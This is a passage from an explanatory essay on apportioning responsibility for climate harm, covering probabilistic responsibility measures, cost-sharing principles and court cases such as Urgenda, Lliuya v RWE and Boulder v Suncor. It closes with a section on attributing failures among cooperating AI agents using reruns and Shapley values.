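- **Risk** considers each way the ambiguities could turn out, and measures how much the act raised the lowest probability of harm the agent could still achieve. It uses the largest of these increases.
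- **Negligence** is the risk of the act minus the risk of the safest act available.

Two simple cases separate them. In one, a man fires at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded, and it is not. In the other, a man throws a stone at a window without knowing whether someone else has thrown one too. Heitzig and Hiller think both men are fully responsible, since each had to assume that his act might matter. The table shows how the measures handle these cases and three general requirements:

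| Requirement | Guaranteed probability | Worst-case probability | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man who fires the empty gun is responsible | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The stone-thrower is responsible even if another stone would have broken the window | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Without uncertainty, somebody is responsible for any avoidable harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Everyone has some way to avoid responsibility | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
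| A larger group is never less responsible than a smaller group within it | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the measures Heitzig and Hiller tested satisfies every requirement, and they conclude that nobody has yet found one that clearly outperforms the others. They did not prove that a better one is impossible. But Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, doubt that any reasonable measure could handle one kind of case well. Suppose humanity must decide whether to warm the Earth without knowing whether an ice age is coming. Either choice could be disastrous, so under the risk measure humanity is fully responsible whatever it does. Under the negligence measure it is not responsible at all, even if it guesses wrong.

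The risk and negligence measures are more convincing in cases of delay. If someone finishes an ice cream before rescuing a drowning stranger, knowing there is a 20% chance the stranger will drown in the meantime, they have a responsibility of 0.2 even if the stranger survives. Similarly, a government that postpones emission cuts would be responsible for the risk it took, even if later technology prevented the damage.

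Heitzig and Hiller also imagine a world assembly in which each country proposes a cap on global emissions and the median proposal wins. A country that proposes a cap that would give an ice sheet a 30% chance of collapsing has a responsibility of 0.3 under the risk and negligence measures, whatever the others propose. Its responsibility is 0 under the other two measures, because one country cannot guarantee any outcome. Total scores can also exceed 1, so they are not probabilities, even though they are measured in units of probability. For example, if voters have two chances to reject a harmful option, a minority that supports it both times scores 2.

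### Europe, the United States and China

Hiller and Heitzig applied the risk and negligence measures to a simplified version of climate policy from 2018 to 2040. The European Union and the United States act as one agent, and China acts as another. Each chooses between continuing to emit at 2017 levels and cutting emissions, without knowing what the other will do. The rest of the world then chooses between the same two options, knowing what both have done. Cutting means staying within an equal per-person share of the 420-billion-tonne carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

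| | EU and US | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions if it cuts (billion tonnes) | 46.4 | 83.5 | 289.9 |
| Emissions if it does not cut (billion tonnes) | 207 | 253 | 391 |
| Responsibility if it cuts | 0 | 0 | not calculated |
| Responsibility if it does not cut | 50% | 66% | not calculated |

The undesired outcome is warming of at least 1.5 degrees. Its probability is at most 34% if total emissions stay within 420 billion tonnes, 35% to 50% up to 580 billion, and 51% to 100% beyond that. Each agent's score matches the largest difference it could make to this probability, using the top of each range. If everyone else cuts, China's choice moves the probability from 34% to 100%, a difference of 66 points. The EU and US make the largest difference if China cuts and the rest of the world does not, because their choice then moves the probability from 50% to 100%.

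Both measures gave the same scores, and the agents' forward-looking responsibility was also 50% and 66%. Hiller and Heitzig point out that neither agent can excuse itself by pointing to the other. The NESS test would also count every high emitter as a cause, but it would not distinguish between them by degree.

The gap between the two scores deserves little weight. If only the EU and US continued to emit at 2017 levels, the total would be 580.4 billion tonnes, just over the threshold, but Hiller and Heitzig place this case just under it. If they had placed it over the threshold, the EU and US would score 66% too. The scores also don't adjust for population. The EU and US would emit about 4.5 times their equal share and China about 3 times, yet China scores higher because its population is larger.

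Hiller and Heitzig describe the example as a proof of concept. It leaves out everything that happened before 2018, which they say a realistic assessment should include.

### Ignorance, poverty and vanished states

The usual defence of early emitters is that they did not know they were causing harm. A British mill owner in 1850 had no reason to think that coal smoke would alter the climate. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but he looked forward to milder weather, so even a reader of his work might not have expected harm. The excuse is weaker for emissions after the scientific warnings of the 1960s, and very weak for those after the UN climate panel's first report in 1990.

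By Callahan and Mankin's estimates, an emitter excused for all its emissions before 1990 would still be responsible for about three fifths of the losses from extreme heat attributed to it when we count from 1850. This assumes that its percentage share of emissions is the same whether we count from 1850 or 1990.

An agent can also be to blame for its ignorance, which is a complete excuse only if the agent could not reasonably have found out. Heitzig and Hiller model humanity's position around the 1970s as a choice between high and low emissions, made without knowing whether the danger was warming or cooling. If humanity cannot find out, the worst-case measure assigns it no responsibility, whatever it chooses. If it could have investigated first and chose not to, its responsibility is 1, even if it then guessed correctly.

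Some oil companies knew about climate change. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes reported in 2017 that ExxonMobil accepted that people were warming the planet in most of the internal documents they studied, but expressed doubt in most of its newspaper advertisements on the subject. The company disputes their analysis.

If an oil company misled people about climate change, it committed a wrong separate from selling oil. The deception also affected how much blame others deserve. A motorist who believed the advertisements had a better excuse than one who knew the truth, and a government whose voters doubted the science would have found it harder to act. But to calculate how much damage the advertising caused, we would need to know how much sooner governments would have acted without it, which is much harder to estimate than the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The company can still deserve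 severe blame for the deception when nobody can measure its effect.

Poverty affects whether someone had an acceptable alternative. The philosopher Henry Shue distinguished *subsistence emissions*, which people need for things like food and warmth, from *luxury emissions*. If a family could cut its emissions only by not cooking, the cost of that alternative in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula is nearly *N*, so the family's blame is close to zero. This works only if we measure cost by how much the loss hurts, since £500 may be a month's food for one household and a weekend away for another.

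The cost of alternatives also changes over time. Jamieson writes that as long as carbon remains the "lifeblood of the global economy", everyone is implicated. But solar power is far cheaper than it was in 1990, so a government that builds a coal-fired power station today has less excuse than one that built the same station then.

Past emissions can benefit people who had no part in them. Blame requires that a person contributed to the harm and had control over that contribution. A 20-year-old in Manchester meets neither condition for the coal used to build the city's railways. She may still owe a debt because she is richer as a result, but that debt would not be a punishment.

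A state can cease to exist before anyone asks it to pay for its emissions. When the Soviet Union, the largest historical emitter in the Carbon Majors database, broke up in 1991, Russia took over its seat at the United Nations and its foreign debts, so a successor can inherit obligations it did not create. We could assign the Soviet climate debt to Russia in the same way, or divide it among the 15 successor states according to where the fuel was extracted or burned. Either method could settle the debt without making a Ukrainian born in 2000 guilty of what Soviet planners did.

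### Three ways to divide the bill

Political philosophers debate three main principles for sharing the costs of climate change. Under *polluter pays*, those who caused the emissions pay in proportion to them. Under *beneficiary pays*, those who gained from the emissions pay, whether or not they caused them. Under *ability to pay*, the rich pay more because paying causes them less hardship.

Suppose three countries have to share a bill of £100 million. The first industrialised early and is still rich. The second also had heavy industry, but its economy collapsed. The third is a financial centre that emitted little but earned a lot by investing in the others' factories. These invented figures show what each would pay, in millions of pounds:

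| | Polluter pays | Beneficiary pays | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich industrial country | 60 | 45 | 35 |
| Poor former industrial country | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Financial centre | 10 | 40 | 60 |

The polluter pays principle fits the ordinary idea that people should clear up their own mess, and it gives everyone a reason to pollute less in future. But, as we have just seen, some polluters are dead, some could not have known they were doing harm, and some are poor. We could reply that the principle is about liability and not blame, so ignorance is no defence. That is persuasive for a company that kept its profits, but less so for a country that has none of the wealth from its factories left.

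The beneficiary-pays principle deals better with dead polluters than the polluter-pays principle does, because their heirs may still hold the gains. But calculating those gains requires a comparison with a world without industrialisation, in which most people now alive would never have been born. The benefits have also spread far beyond the countries that emitted the most, for example through vaccines and fertiliser. And if some emissions were simply wasteful, the principle makes nobody pay for them, because nobody benefited.

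Dividing costs by ability to pay requires no record of past emissions. It covers emissions from states that no longer exist as easily as any others, and no one has to pay more than they can afford. For this reason, it resembles Jamieson's intervention-responsibility. The financial centre could fairly object that it is paying mostly for other countries' pollution, and a country that had grown rich on clean energy would have a stronger complaint.

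The philosopher Simon Caney combines the principles. He argues that polluters should pay for the harm they do, with exceptions for the poor, and that the rich should cover the rest, especially if their wealth came from activities that harmed the climate. This seems better than any single principle, since each fills a gap that another leaves. The 1992 United Nations climate convention also combines contribution and capacity, in the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". It doesn't specify how much weight each should have, and governments have argued about that ever since.

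### Blaming a group but none of its members

We have been treating companies and states as agents that can know things and make choices. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and weigh the evidence, and controls what it does. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions.

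List and Pettit also show that a group's judgement can differ from that of every member. Suppose three directors will open a mine only if it is profitable, legal and safe for the neighbours, and they take a majority vote on each question:

| | Profitable? | Legal? | Safe? | Should it open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
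| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Every director thinks the mine should stay closed, but the company opens it because all three questions received a majority. If the neighbours fall ill, director 1 can say that she voted against the mine on safety grounds. The others made an honest mistake about safety and also thought the mine should not open.

We might still blame the directors for adopting this procedure, or for keeping quiet when they saw the result. List and Pettit accept that members can be responsible too, but they argue that the company may be to blame for more than its members are. They also argue that if we could never blame companies, people would have a reason to form one before doing something harmful.

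The world's emitters have no board and no votes, so they are not an agent in this sense. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even an unorganised collection of people can sometimes be responsible. She imagined seven strangers in a subway carriage, one of whom attacks another. The other five could easily stop the attack together, and any reasonable person would see what they should do. Held thinks they are responsible if they do nothing. When it is not obvious what to do, she thinks strangers can still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide.

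Held's first argument hardly applies to motorists, who cannot see one another and would not agree on what to do. The second applies better to them, because they can vote and join campaigns. It applies best to states, which are already organised to make such decisions.

If a group is to blame, we may not be able to divide the blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a 1968 argument by David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a delicious stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient contributes a specific amount of it. Cooper thought a group as a whole could likewise be to blame without any particular member being to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern note that he would probably reject the efficiency axiom, which requires dividing all of the group's blame among its members.

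Cooper's comparison is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 0.006 for each fisherman, but a weaker reason to excuse the fishermen. A cook who uses rotten meat has done something wrong, even if nobody can say what percentage of the bad taste comes from the meat.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term *responsibility void* for a case in which no individual is responsible for a collective outcome. On their account, a person is responsible if they acted as an agent, their act passes the NESS test, and they had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to the harm. This makes voids rarer than the problem of many hands suggests. Every fisherman who overfished is responsible, because he was part of a set large enough to kill the fish and could have chosen not to overfish.

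Voids can still occur when people have to coordinate. For example, two operators must each open one of two valves, and a tank will burst if they both open the same one. Neither can see or contact the other. Both open the left valve, and the tank bursts. Each act was necessary for the accident, but opening the right valve would have been just as risky, so neither operator had a safer alternative and neither is responsible. Braham and van Hees also warn of *fragmentation*, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome and nobody is responsible for the whole.

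Heitzig and Hiller do not consider voids in individual responsibility a serious problem as long as some group is responsible. They discuss three walkers who free a jogger from under a fallen tree that any two of them could have lifted. By the guaranteed and worst-case measures, no single walker is responsible for the rescue, but every pair is. They also point out that people who could have coordinated and failed to do so are more responsible than people who had no chance to. If one operator could have telephoned the other, neither would have an excuse for guessing. Governments have had a chance to coordinate at a climate conference almost every year since 1995.

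## How courts treat many contributors

A court has to decide whether anyone must pay for a harm, even when experts disagree about how much of it each party caused. Courts usually start from the but-for test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Several wrongdoers could all escape liability under this test, so judges have made exceptions, many of them in cases about dust, asbestos and drugs.

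### Exceptions to the but-for test

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had caught a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Most of the dust came from a machine for which his employer was not at fault. The rest came from grinders whose dust extractors the employer had neglected. The worker could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the grinders' dust, but the House of Lords held the employer fully liable because that dust had made a *material contribution* to the disease, meaning more than a trivial one. A court applying this rule to the lake could hold factory B liable for the dead fish, as the NESS test would suggest, because a quarter of the waste came from B.

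English courts later began to divide damages when each exposure made a disease worse. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), a man with asbestosis sued an employer responsible for about half of his asbestos exposure and recovered 75% of his damages.

In a harder case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer. More asbestos makes mesothelioma more likely but not more severe, and doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had started it. In an English civil court, a claimant must show that a claim is more likely to be true than not. If two employers had exposed a man equally, neither was more likely than not to be the source, so he would have lost against both. The House of Lords held that the workers could win by proving that each employer had materially increased the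 risk.

Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the same court decided that such an employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Many of the other employers and their insurers no longer existed, so families stood to lose a large part of their compensation. Within three months, Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma and made each responsible employer liable for the whole loss.

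The California Supreme Court had already developed another rule, *market-share liability*, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court held that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. Over many cases, a company that had sold 30% of the drug would pay for roughly the 30% of injuries that its pills had caused.

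In a climate claim based on a company's share of emissions, the percentage means something different than it did in Sindell's case. One company had made the pills that harmed Sindell, so 30% was the probability that a given defendant had made them. Greenhouse gases from every emitter add to the same warming, so a 3% share of emissions measures an actual contribution. In this respect a climate claimant has the easier case, because she doesn't ask the court to hold companies liable that probably did nothing to her. But she also has to show how much of her flood or heatwave was due to warming, which has no equivalent in Sindell's case.

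### When one defendant cannot pay

Courts also have to decide how much the claimant can collect from each defendant. Under *joint and several liability*, each defendant owes the claimant the whole award, and a defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others. Under *proportionate liability*, each owes only its own share.

Suppose a fishery wins £100 from the three factories, and the court sets their shares at £50, £25 and £25, in proportion to their waste. Factory A then turns out to be insolvent.

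| | A pays | B pays | C pays | Fishery receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three solvent, either rule | £50 | £25 | £25 | £100 |
| A insolvent, joint and several | £0 | £50 | £50 | £100 |
| A insolvent, proportionate | £0 | £25 | £25 | £50 |

The second row assumes that B and C split A's missing £50 equally. The fishery could still demand the full £100 from C and leave C to pursue B for half of it.

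Both rules start from the same shares and differ only in who bears the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay. Joint and several liability puts that risk on the other wrongdoers, which seems fairer than putting it on a fishery that did nothing wrong. C can object that it is paying double because another wrongdoer went bankrupt. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability in response to complaints like this.

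In a climate case, almost all the contributors are absent from the lawsuit. Some no longer exist, some are foreign states with immunity, and billions are people who emit too little to be worth suing. Under joint and several liability, a company responsible for 0.4% of the world's emissions could owe the whole loss, 250 times its share, with little hope of recovering the excess from the other contributors. Under proportionate liability, a claimant who sues only that company recovers 0.4% of her loss, which may not cover her legal fees.

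### "A drop in the ocean"

Claimants who sue governments often ask for emissions cuts rather than damages, so the court doesn't have to divide a loss among contributors. Governments have usually answered that their own emissions are too small to matter.

The Dutch Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Urgenda* (2019). Urgenda, an environmental foundation, wanted the state to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Netherlands emits well under 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, and the government argued that a deeper cut would make hardly any difference. The court replied that accepting this argument would let any country escape its part of the responsibility by pointing to other countries or to its own small share. It also held that no reduction is negligible, because each one leaves more of the carbon budget unused.

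The judges still needed a figure for the Dutch share of the effort. They cautiously chose 25%, the bottom of the range the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had given for developed countries as a group. But that range did not show what the Netherlands in particular owed.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights went further and addressed the but-for test directly. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little to protect them from heatwaves. The court did not require them to show that the harm would have been avoided but for the government's failures. It was enough that the government had failed to take reasonable measures that could have had "a real prospect" of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm. The court also held that each state had its own share of responsibility, whatever other states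 did. By 16 votes to 1, it found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had set no adequate limit on its total emissions.

The "real prospect" test resembles the expected-harm reply to the Sunday driver, since neither requires proof that one emitter was decisive. However, the court was much stricter about who could complain. It rejected four individual women's applications because they had not shown that climate change affected them personally and intensely enough, and it let only the association proceed.

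The International Court of Justice considered relations between states in its July 2025 advisory opinion, which, as Mondaq notes, is not binding. The judges unanimously concluded that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate may be an internationally wrongful act and may require reparation. A state can commit such an act without causing measurable damage, so causation matters mainly when another state seeks reparation.

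For reparation, the court kept its usual requirement of a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and the injury. Much as the campaign group Plan B did, it separated the question of whether climate change caused a particular event or trend from the question of how far the resulting damage can be attributed to a particular state or group of states. The judges accepted that the link is more tenuous than for local pollution, but thought a court could still establish it case by case.

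The court also held that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each wrongdoing state separately. It considered it scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present, but gave no formula for converting contributions into shares of compensation. Such a formula would need a baseline. Under the opinion, a state commits a wrong by breaching its obligations, not by emitting as such, which suggests that the baseline should be what the state could lawfully have emitted rather than zero.

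### A house below a glacial lake

Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, in the Peruvian Andes, below a lake that melting glaciers have enlarged. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company and Europe's largest single emitter of carbon dioxide. According to Noerr (2025), he wanted a declaration that RWE must pay toward protecting his house from a flood in proportion to its share of global emissions. He first put that share at 0.47%, or about €17,000 of the cost, using Heede's work on the carbon majors, and later lowered it to 0.38%.

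The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016 because it found no sufficient causal link, and Lliuya appealed to the higher regional court in Hamm. The evidence on appeal included a site visit in Peru in 2022 and a two-day expert hearing in March 2025, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025).

Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets a property owner demand that someone prevent an imminent interference with the property. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that whoever is responsible for the interference must pay to remove it, regardless of fault. The Hamm court accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable under this rule for its share of the costs. It held that the distance between a power station and the threatened house is irrelevant (passage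 translated in Bird & Bird's *Germany*). It also considered the danger foreseeable from about the mid-1960s, which supports Heede's objection to starting the count in 1990.

Lliuya still lost, in May 2025, because the danger to his house was not imminent. The court's experts estimated about a 1% chance that a flood from the lake would reach the house within 30 years, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to threaten the building. The judges therefore never had to decide how much RWE's emissions had added to the risk.

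Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* calls the findings on liability groundbreaking. They matter because a senior court accepted the proportional rule for a company with less than half a percent of global emissions. But no court has yet ordered RWE to pay, and a claimant in more immediate danger would still have to prove the physical link that Lliuya's case left untested.

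### Boulder against two oil companies

In the United States, the main dispute so far has been about which law applies. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 under state law. They say the companies increased sales and emissions by deceiving the public about fossil fuels, and they want the companies to pay part of the local cost of wildfires, heat and floods. In May 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026.

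The justices are considering whether federal law prevents Boulder from using Colorado law at all, not whether the companies misled anyone or caused any of the damage. No jury has heard the evidence, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). The court also asked whether it has jurisdiction this early in the case.

Much depends on how the justices describe the claim. Colorado has a strong case for applying its own law if the claim is about deception and local injury. But if it is about worldwide emissions, National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that earlier rulings on pollution between states become much more important. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took the second view, CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reports. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to the suits that states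 brought against tobacco and opioid companies.

According to Grist (2026), the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, warned that Boulder could sue him for contributing to climate change by refilling his car in Colorado. The example is weaker than it sounds, because a motorist who buys petrol has deceived nobody, but it shows why Boulder stresses deception. If producing fuel were wrong simply because it adds to warming, it would be harder to explain why the buyer is not liable too.

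The court had not ruled by 20 November 2026 (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*). CBS News expects a decision by summer 2027. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, and a 4–4 tie among the remaining justices would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

If the case goes to trial, Boulder will have to prove causation, which is not at issue in the appeal. That includes showing how much extra fuel people burned because of the alleged deception. Colorado generally limits each defendant's share of damages to its own percentage of fault, but it makes an exception for defendants who conspired, and Boulder alleges a conspiracy.

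### A mine whose coal burns abroad

Two days after the Boulder argument, the High Court of Australia decided a case about future emissions. MACH Energy wanted to keep its Mount Pleasant coal mine in New South Wales open for another 22 years and extract another 406 million tonnes of coal. About 98% of the expected emissions were scope 3, mostly from customers burning the coal overseas. The state's Independent Planning Commission approved the extension in 2022. It imposed conditions on the mine's own emissions but not on its customers' emissions, which it thought the Paris Agreement and other countries' policies would deal with.

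A planning rule required the commission to consider conditions to minimise greenhouse gas emissions "to the greatest extent practicable". The court held, by three judges to two, that the rule covers scope 3 emissions and that the commission had not complied with it. Justice Michelle Gordon criticised the commission for considering only whether other policies "appropriately regulated and accounted for" those emissions, according to Climate Case Chart. Justice James Edelman objected that the commission had focused on just 2% of the total emissions, according to Otago Daily Times' *Australia's top court rules against coal mine in landmark climate case*.

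The commission had treated the emissions as belonging to the countries that burned the coal, as territorial accounting does. The majority held that another country's duty to count a tonne did not relieve the commission of its own duty to consider reducing it. It did not replace territorial accounting with an extraction-based rule or hold the mine responsible for any damage. The commission's duty is a forward-looking responsibility, which two parties can have for the same tonne without double counting.

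The duty is also limited, because the commission may consider scope 3 conditions and decide against them. It did so for an earlier gas project, which National Law Review's *New South Wales* contrasts with the Mount Pleasant case. The High Court sent that case back to a lower court to determine whether the approval can be repaired or must be declared invalid.

Separately, the judges unanimously rejected the lower appeal court's view that the commission had to examine local climate impacts as a separate step. They left open whether climate change can count as an impact "in the locality" of a mine. *Scope 3 In Scope* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that Edelman saw a strong argument that the "likely impacts" of a development include any non-trivial contribution to emissions. This is close to the idea of material contribution, but he did not need to decide the point.

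Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling will influence other jurisdictions. Hilson (2026), in *A New Frontier for Project-Based Climate Litigation*, expects it to matter elsewhere, including in Europe, even though it depends on the wording of one state's law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks its effect must be considered case by case. The head of Western Australia's mining chamber said the ruling would only drive gas investment to competing countries. This is the familiar argument that somebody else will supply the fuel, and it is more relevant to which conditions would work than to whether to consider any.

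### Dividing $75 billion by statute

In 2024, Vermont and New York passed climate superfund laws modelled on the federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. Both states wrote a formula into their laws to try to avoid arguing over causation in each case.

New York fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years, for projects such as better storm drains and roads. It would charge fossil fuel producers and refiners responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions worldwide from 2000 to 2024. A company's bill is

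$75 billion × the company's emissions / the emissions of all companies above the threshold.

Suppose those companies were together responsible for 400 billion tons. One with 10 billion tons would owe 10/400 of the money, or about $1.9 billion. If the law instead divided by the whole world's emissions, say 800 billion tons, that company would owe about $0.9 billion and New York would collect only half of the money. Under the law's formula, the largest companies therefore pay for the emissions of everyone below the threshold and of any company New York has no power to charge.

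Vermont's law counts emissions from 1995 to 2024 and uses the same threshold of a billion tons. It leaves the total to the state treasurer, who estimates what those emissions have cost Vermont. Each company owes a part of that cost based on its share of emissions. This ties what companies owe more closely to actual harm, but it requires the kind of damage estimates that researchers still dispute.

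Both formulas use the proportional rule. They ignore fault, so a company that published honest warnings about climate change would pay the same as one that hid them, if their emissions were equal. They also need a rule for a barrel of oil that one company pumps and another refines, or they will count its emissions twice.

Two federal judges have blocked New York's law. On 31 August 2026, Brenda Sannes held that it was "simply beyond the limits of state law", as quoted in Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026). On 23 September, P. Kevin Castel permanently barred the state from enforcing it. According to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*, he held that charging companies for worldwide emissions amounts to regulating those emissions, which the federal Clean Air Act does not let states do, and that charging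 for activity abroad intrudes on foreign policy.

State senator Liz Krueger, who sponsored the law, argued that a legislature raising revenue is different from a city suing for damages, according to WXXI News' *Federal judge strikes down NY climate change law* (2026). Sannes thought the difference didn't matter, because either way the state makes companies pay for climate change. New York was likely to appeal, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Invalidates New York Climate Change Superfund Act*. Vermont's law remained in effect while a challenge to it was pending.

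### Should courts divide the bill?

Opponents of the lawsuits argue that judges and juries are the wrong people to divide the cost of a global problem. Shanmugam told the Supreme Court that if Boulder wins, about 90,000 municipalities could ask juries to set energy policy by imposing huge damages on selected producers. Maryland's highest court gave a similar reason for dismissing three climate suits in 2026. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* quotes one of the court's judges, who wrote that the local governments were using state law "to regulate global conduct". Foreign state-owned producers, which emit more than the companies being sued, would mostly escape liability.

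Many lawsuits don't by themselves make a company pay more than its share. If every court charged a company with 3% of emissions for 3% of the local damage, it would pay 3% of the total, however many cities sued. Courts could overcharge it if they used joint and several liability, or the all-but-one method when the shares add up to more than the loss. Courts that avoid both could still treat companies inconsistently, because courts in Colorado and Hawaii don't have to count emissions from the same start date.

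The main argument for using the courts is that they already decide similar cases. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that state courts hear other cases in which conduct elsewhere has wide effects, such as mass injuries from a product. A court can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which matters if the company's deception is part of the wrong. Judges also have to rule on a claim, while a legislature can postpone the issue indefinitely.

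Merner (2026) adds in *Two High Courts Grapple With Climate Accountability* that the Australian ruling shows courts can handle climate science. Merner works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which took part in that case. The ruling is weak evidence of this because the judges interpreted a planning rule and did not have to trace any damage to its causes or put a price on it.

Courts seem best suited to claims about a specific wrong or cost, such as a deceptive advertising campaign or a dam above a town. Choosing a start date, a baseline and a list of payers for all climate costs is more like setting a tax, which an elected legislature has more right to do. But the New York rulings stop a state legislature from making that choice, and Congress, which could make it for the whole country, has not done so. Unless the courts allow claims like Boulder's, local taxpayers will keep paying most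 of the cost.

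## Finding which AI agent caused a joint failure

A programmer can often test how one AI agent affected a group's outcome by rerunning the group with that agent replaced. Climate scientists have to use models to answer this kind of counterfactual question.

An *AI agent* is a program, usually built on a large language model like those behind chatbots, that can take actions such as searching the web, running code or sending messages to other agents. Developers often split a job among several agents, so that one plans the work, another looks up facts, another writes a program and another checks it. If the result is wrong, the developer wants to find out which agent caused the failure and at which step, a task researchers call *failure attribution*.

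### What a rerun can tell us

Someone investigating a failure among AI agents has much of the evidence that the climate case lacks. A log can record every message the agents sent and every tool they used. The investigator can also stop a copy of the run at any step, change what one agent did, and let the others continue from there. She can repeat this hundreds of times if necessary.

A failed run can be hard to reproduce. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a team that failed once may succeed the next time, even if nobody has changed it. The outside world may also have changed if an agent searched the web or wrote to a database. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed situations are faithful enough to use in later analysis. Long runs add another difficulty, because an early mistake can stay hidden for many steps. Some logs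 in the best-known test have 130 steps, and a wrong figure at step 5 may do no visible damage until the end.

The agents also react to one another. If we replace a coder, the reviewer reads different code and makes different comments, so the change in the result partly reflects the reviewer's reaction. Similarly, if one oil company leaves a barrel in the ground, rival producers pump more.

It is also unclear what to compare an agent with. A factory's baseline can be zero discharge, but if we remove the coder, the reviewer has no program to check. We have to replace the coder with something, such as a stronger model, the same model with clearer instructions, or a human programmer. The coder's contribution depends on which we choose.

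### A coder and a reviewer

Suppose a coder writes programs and a reviewer checks them before release. We choose a substitute for each agent and run the same job many times with every combination:

| Coder | Reviewer | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 80% |
| Substitute | Original | 20% |
| Original | Substitute | 30% |
| Substitute | Substitute | 10% |

The two substitutes together still fail 10% of the time, so there are 70 percentage points to explain. The rules from the lake example divide them as follows:

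| Rule | Coder | Reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-but-one | 80 − 20 = 60 | 80 − 30 = 50 | 110 |
| Add-one-to-none | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The all-but-one scores add up to more than 70 because 40 points arise only when the original coder works with the original reviewer, and the method counts those points in full for both agents. The Shapley value splits them equally between the two.

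A developer who can afford to replace only one agent should use the all-but-one figures. Replacing the coder would lower the failure rate by 60 points, and replacing the reviewer by 50. The Shapley shares don't predict either drop, but they are more useful if two companies supplied the agents and have to split the cost of a refund.

All these figures depend on the choice of substitutes. Suppose the substitute reviewer were a human expert who caught every bug, so the team never failed with her in it. The Shapley shares would then be 30 for the original coder and 50 for the original reviewer. The reviewer would now have the larger share, although neither original agent had changed.

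With 100 runs of each combination in the first table, or 400 in all, chance would also lead us to put the two Shapley shares in the wrong order about one time in 20.

### What the agents could have done instead

Mu and Najib compare agents with their own best conduct rather than with substitutes, since they assume that everyone outside a group does whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example of two cars crashing on the snowy road, the first car got a responsibility score of 0.64 and the second got 0.24, because the first was better able to stop.

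If braking had been certain to stop the second car, Mu and Najib think it should bear more of the responsibility. Their formula would then give it 0.6 and the first car 0.4. If both cars brake and still collide, neither bears any responsibility, because neither could have done better.

This seems right for drivers who can only use the cars they are in. But it also lets an agent lower its score by being less capable. If the first car had been as bad at stopping as the second, its score would have been 0.32 instead of 0.64. An owner who let his tyres wear out would therefore seem less responsible for not braking, unless we judged the neglect of the tyres as a separate act. A company could lower an AI agent's score in the same way, by making the agent worse at avoiding harm.

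Mu and Najib also consider how agents would behave if they knew about the scores. Each agent would weigh its reward, such as arriving sooner, against its share of responsibility for a crash. Mu and Najib show how to compute combinations of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

All of this requires a complete model of the situation, with every possible action and the probability of each result. We can write one for a road junction, but not for a language model that produces a thousand lines of code, because nobody knows the best program it could have written. In that case, an investigator has to go back to choosing a substitute.

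### Sharing credit during training

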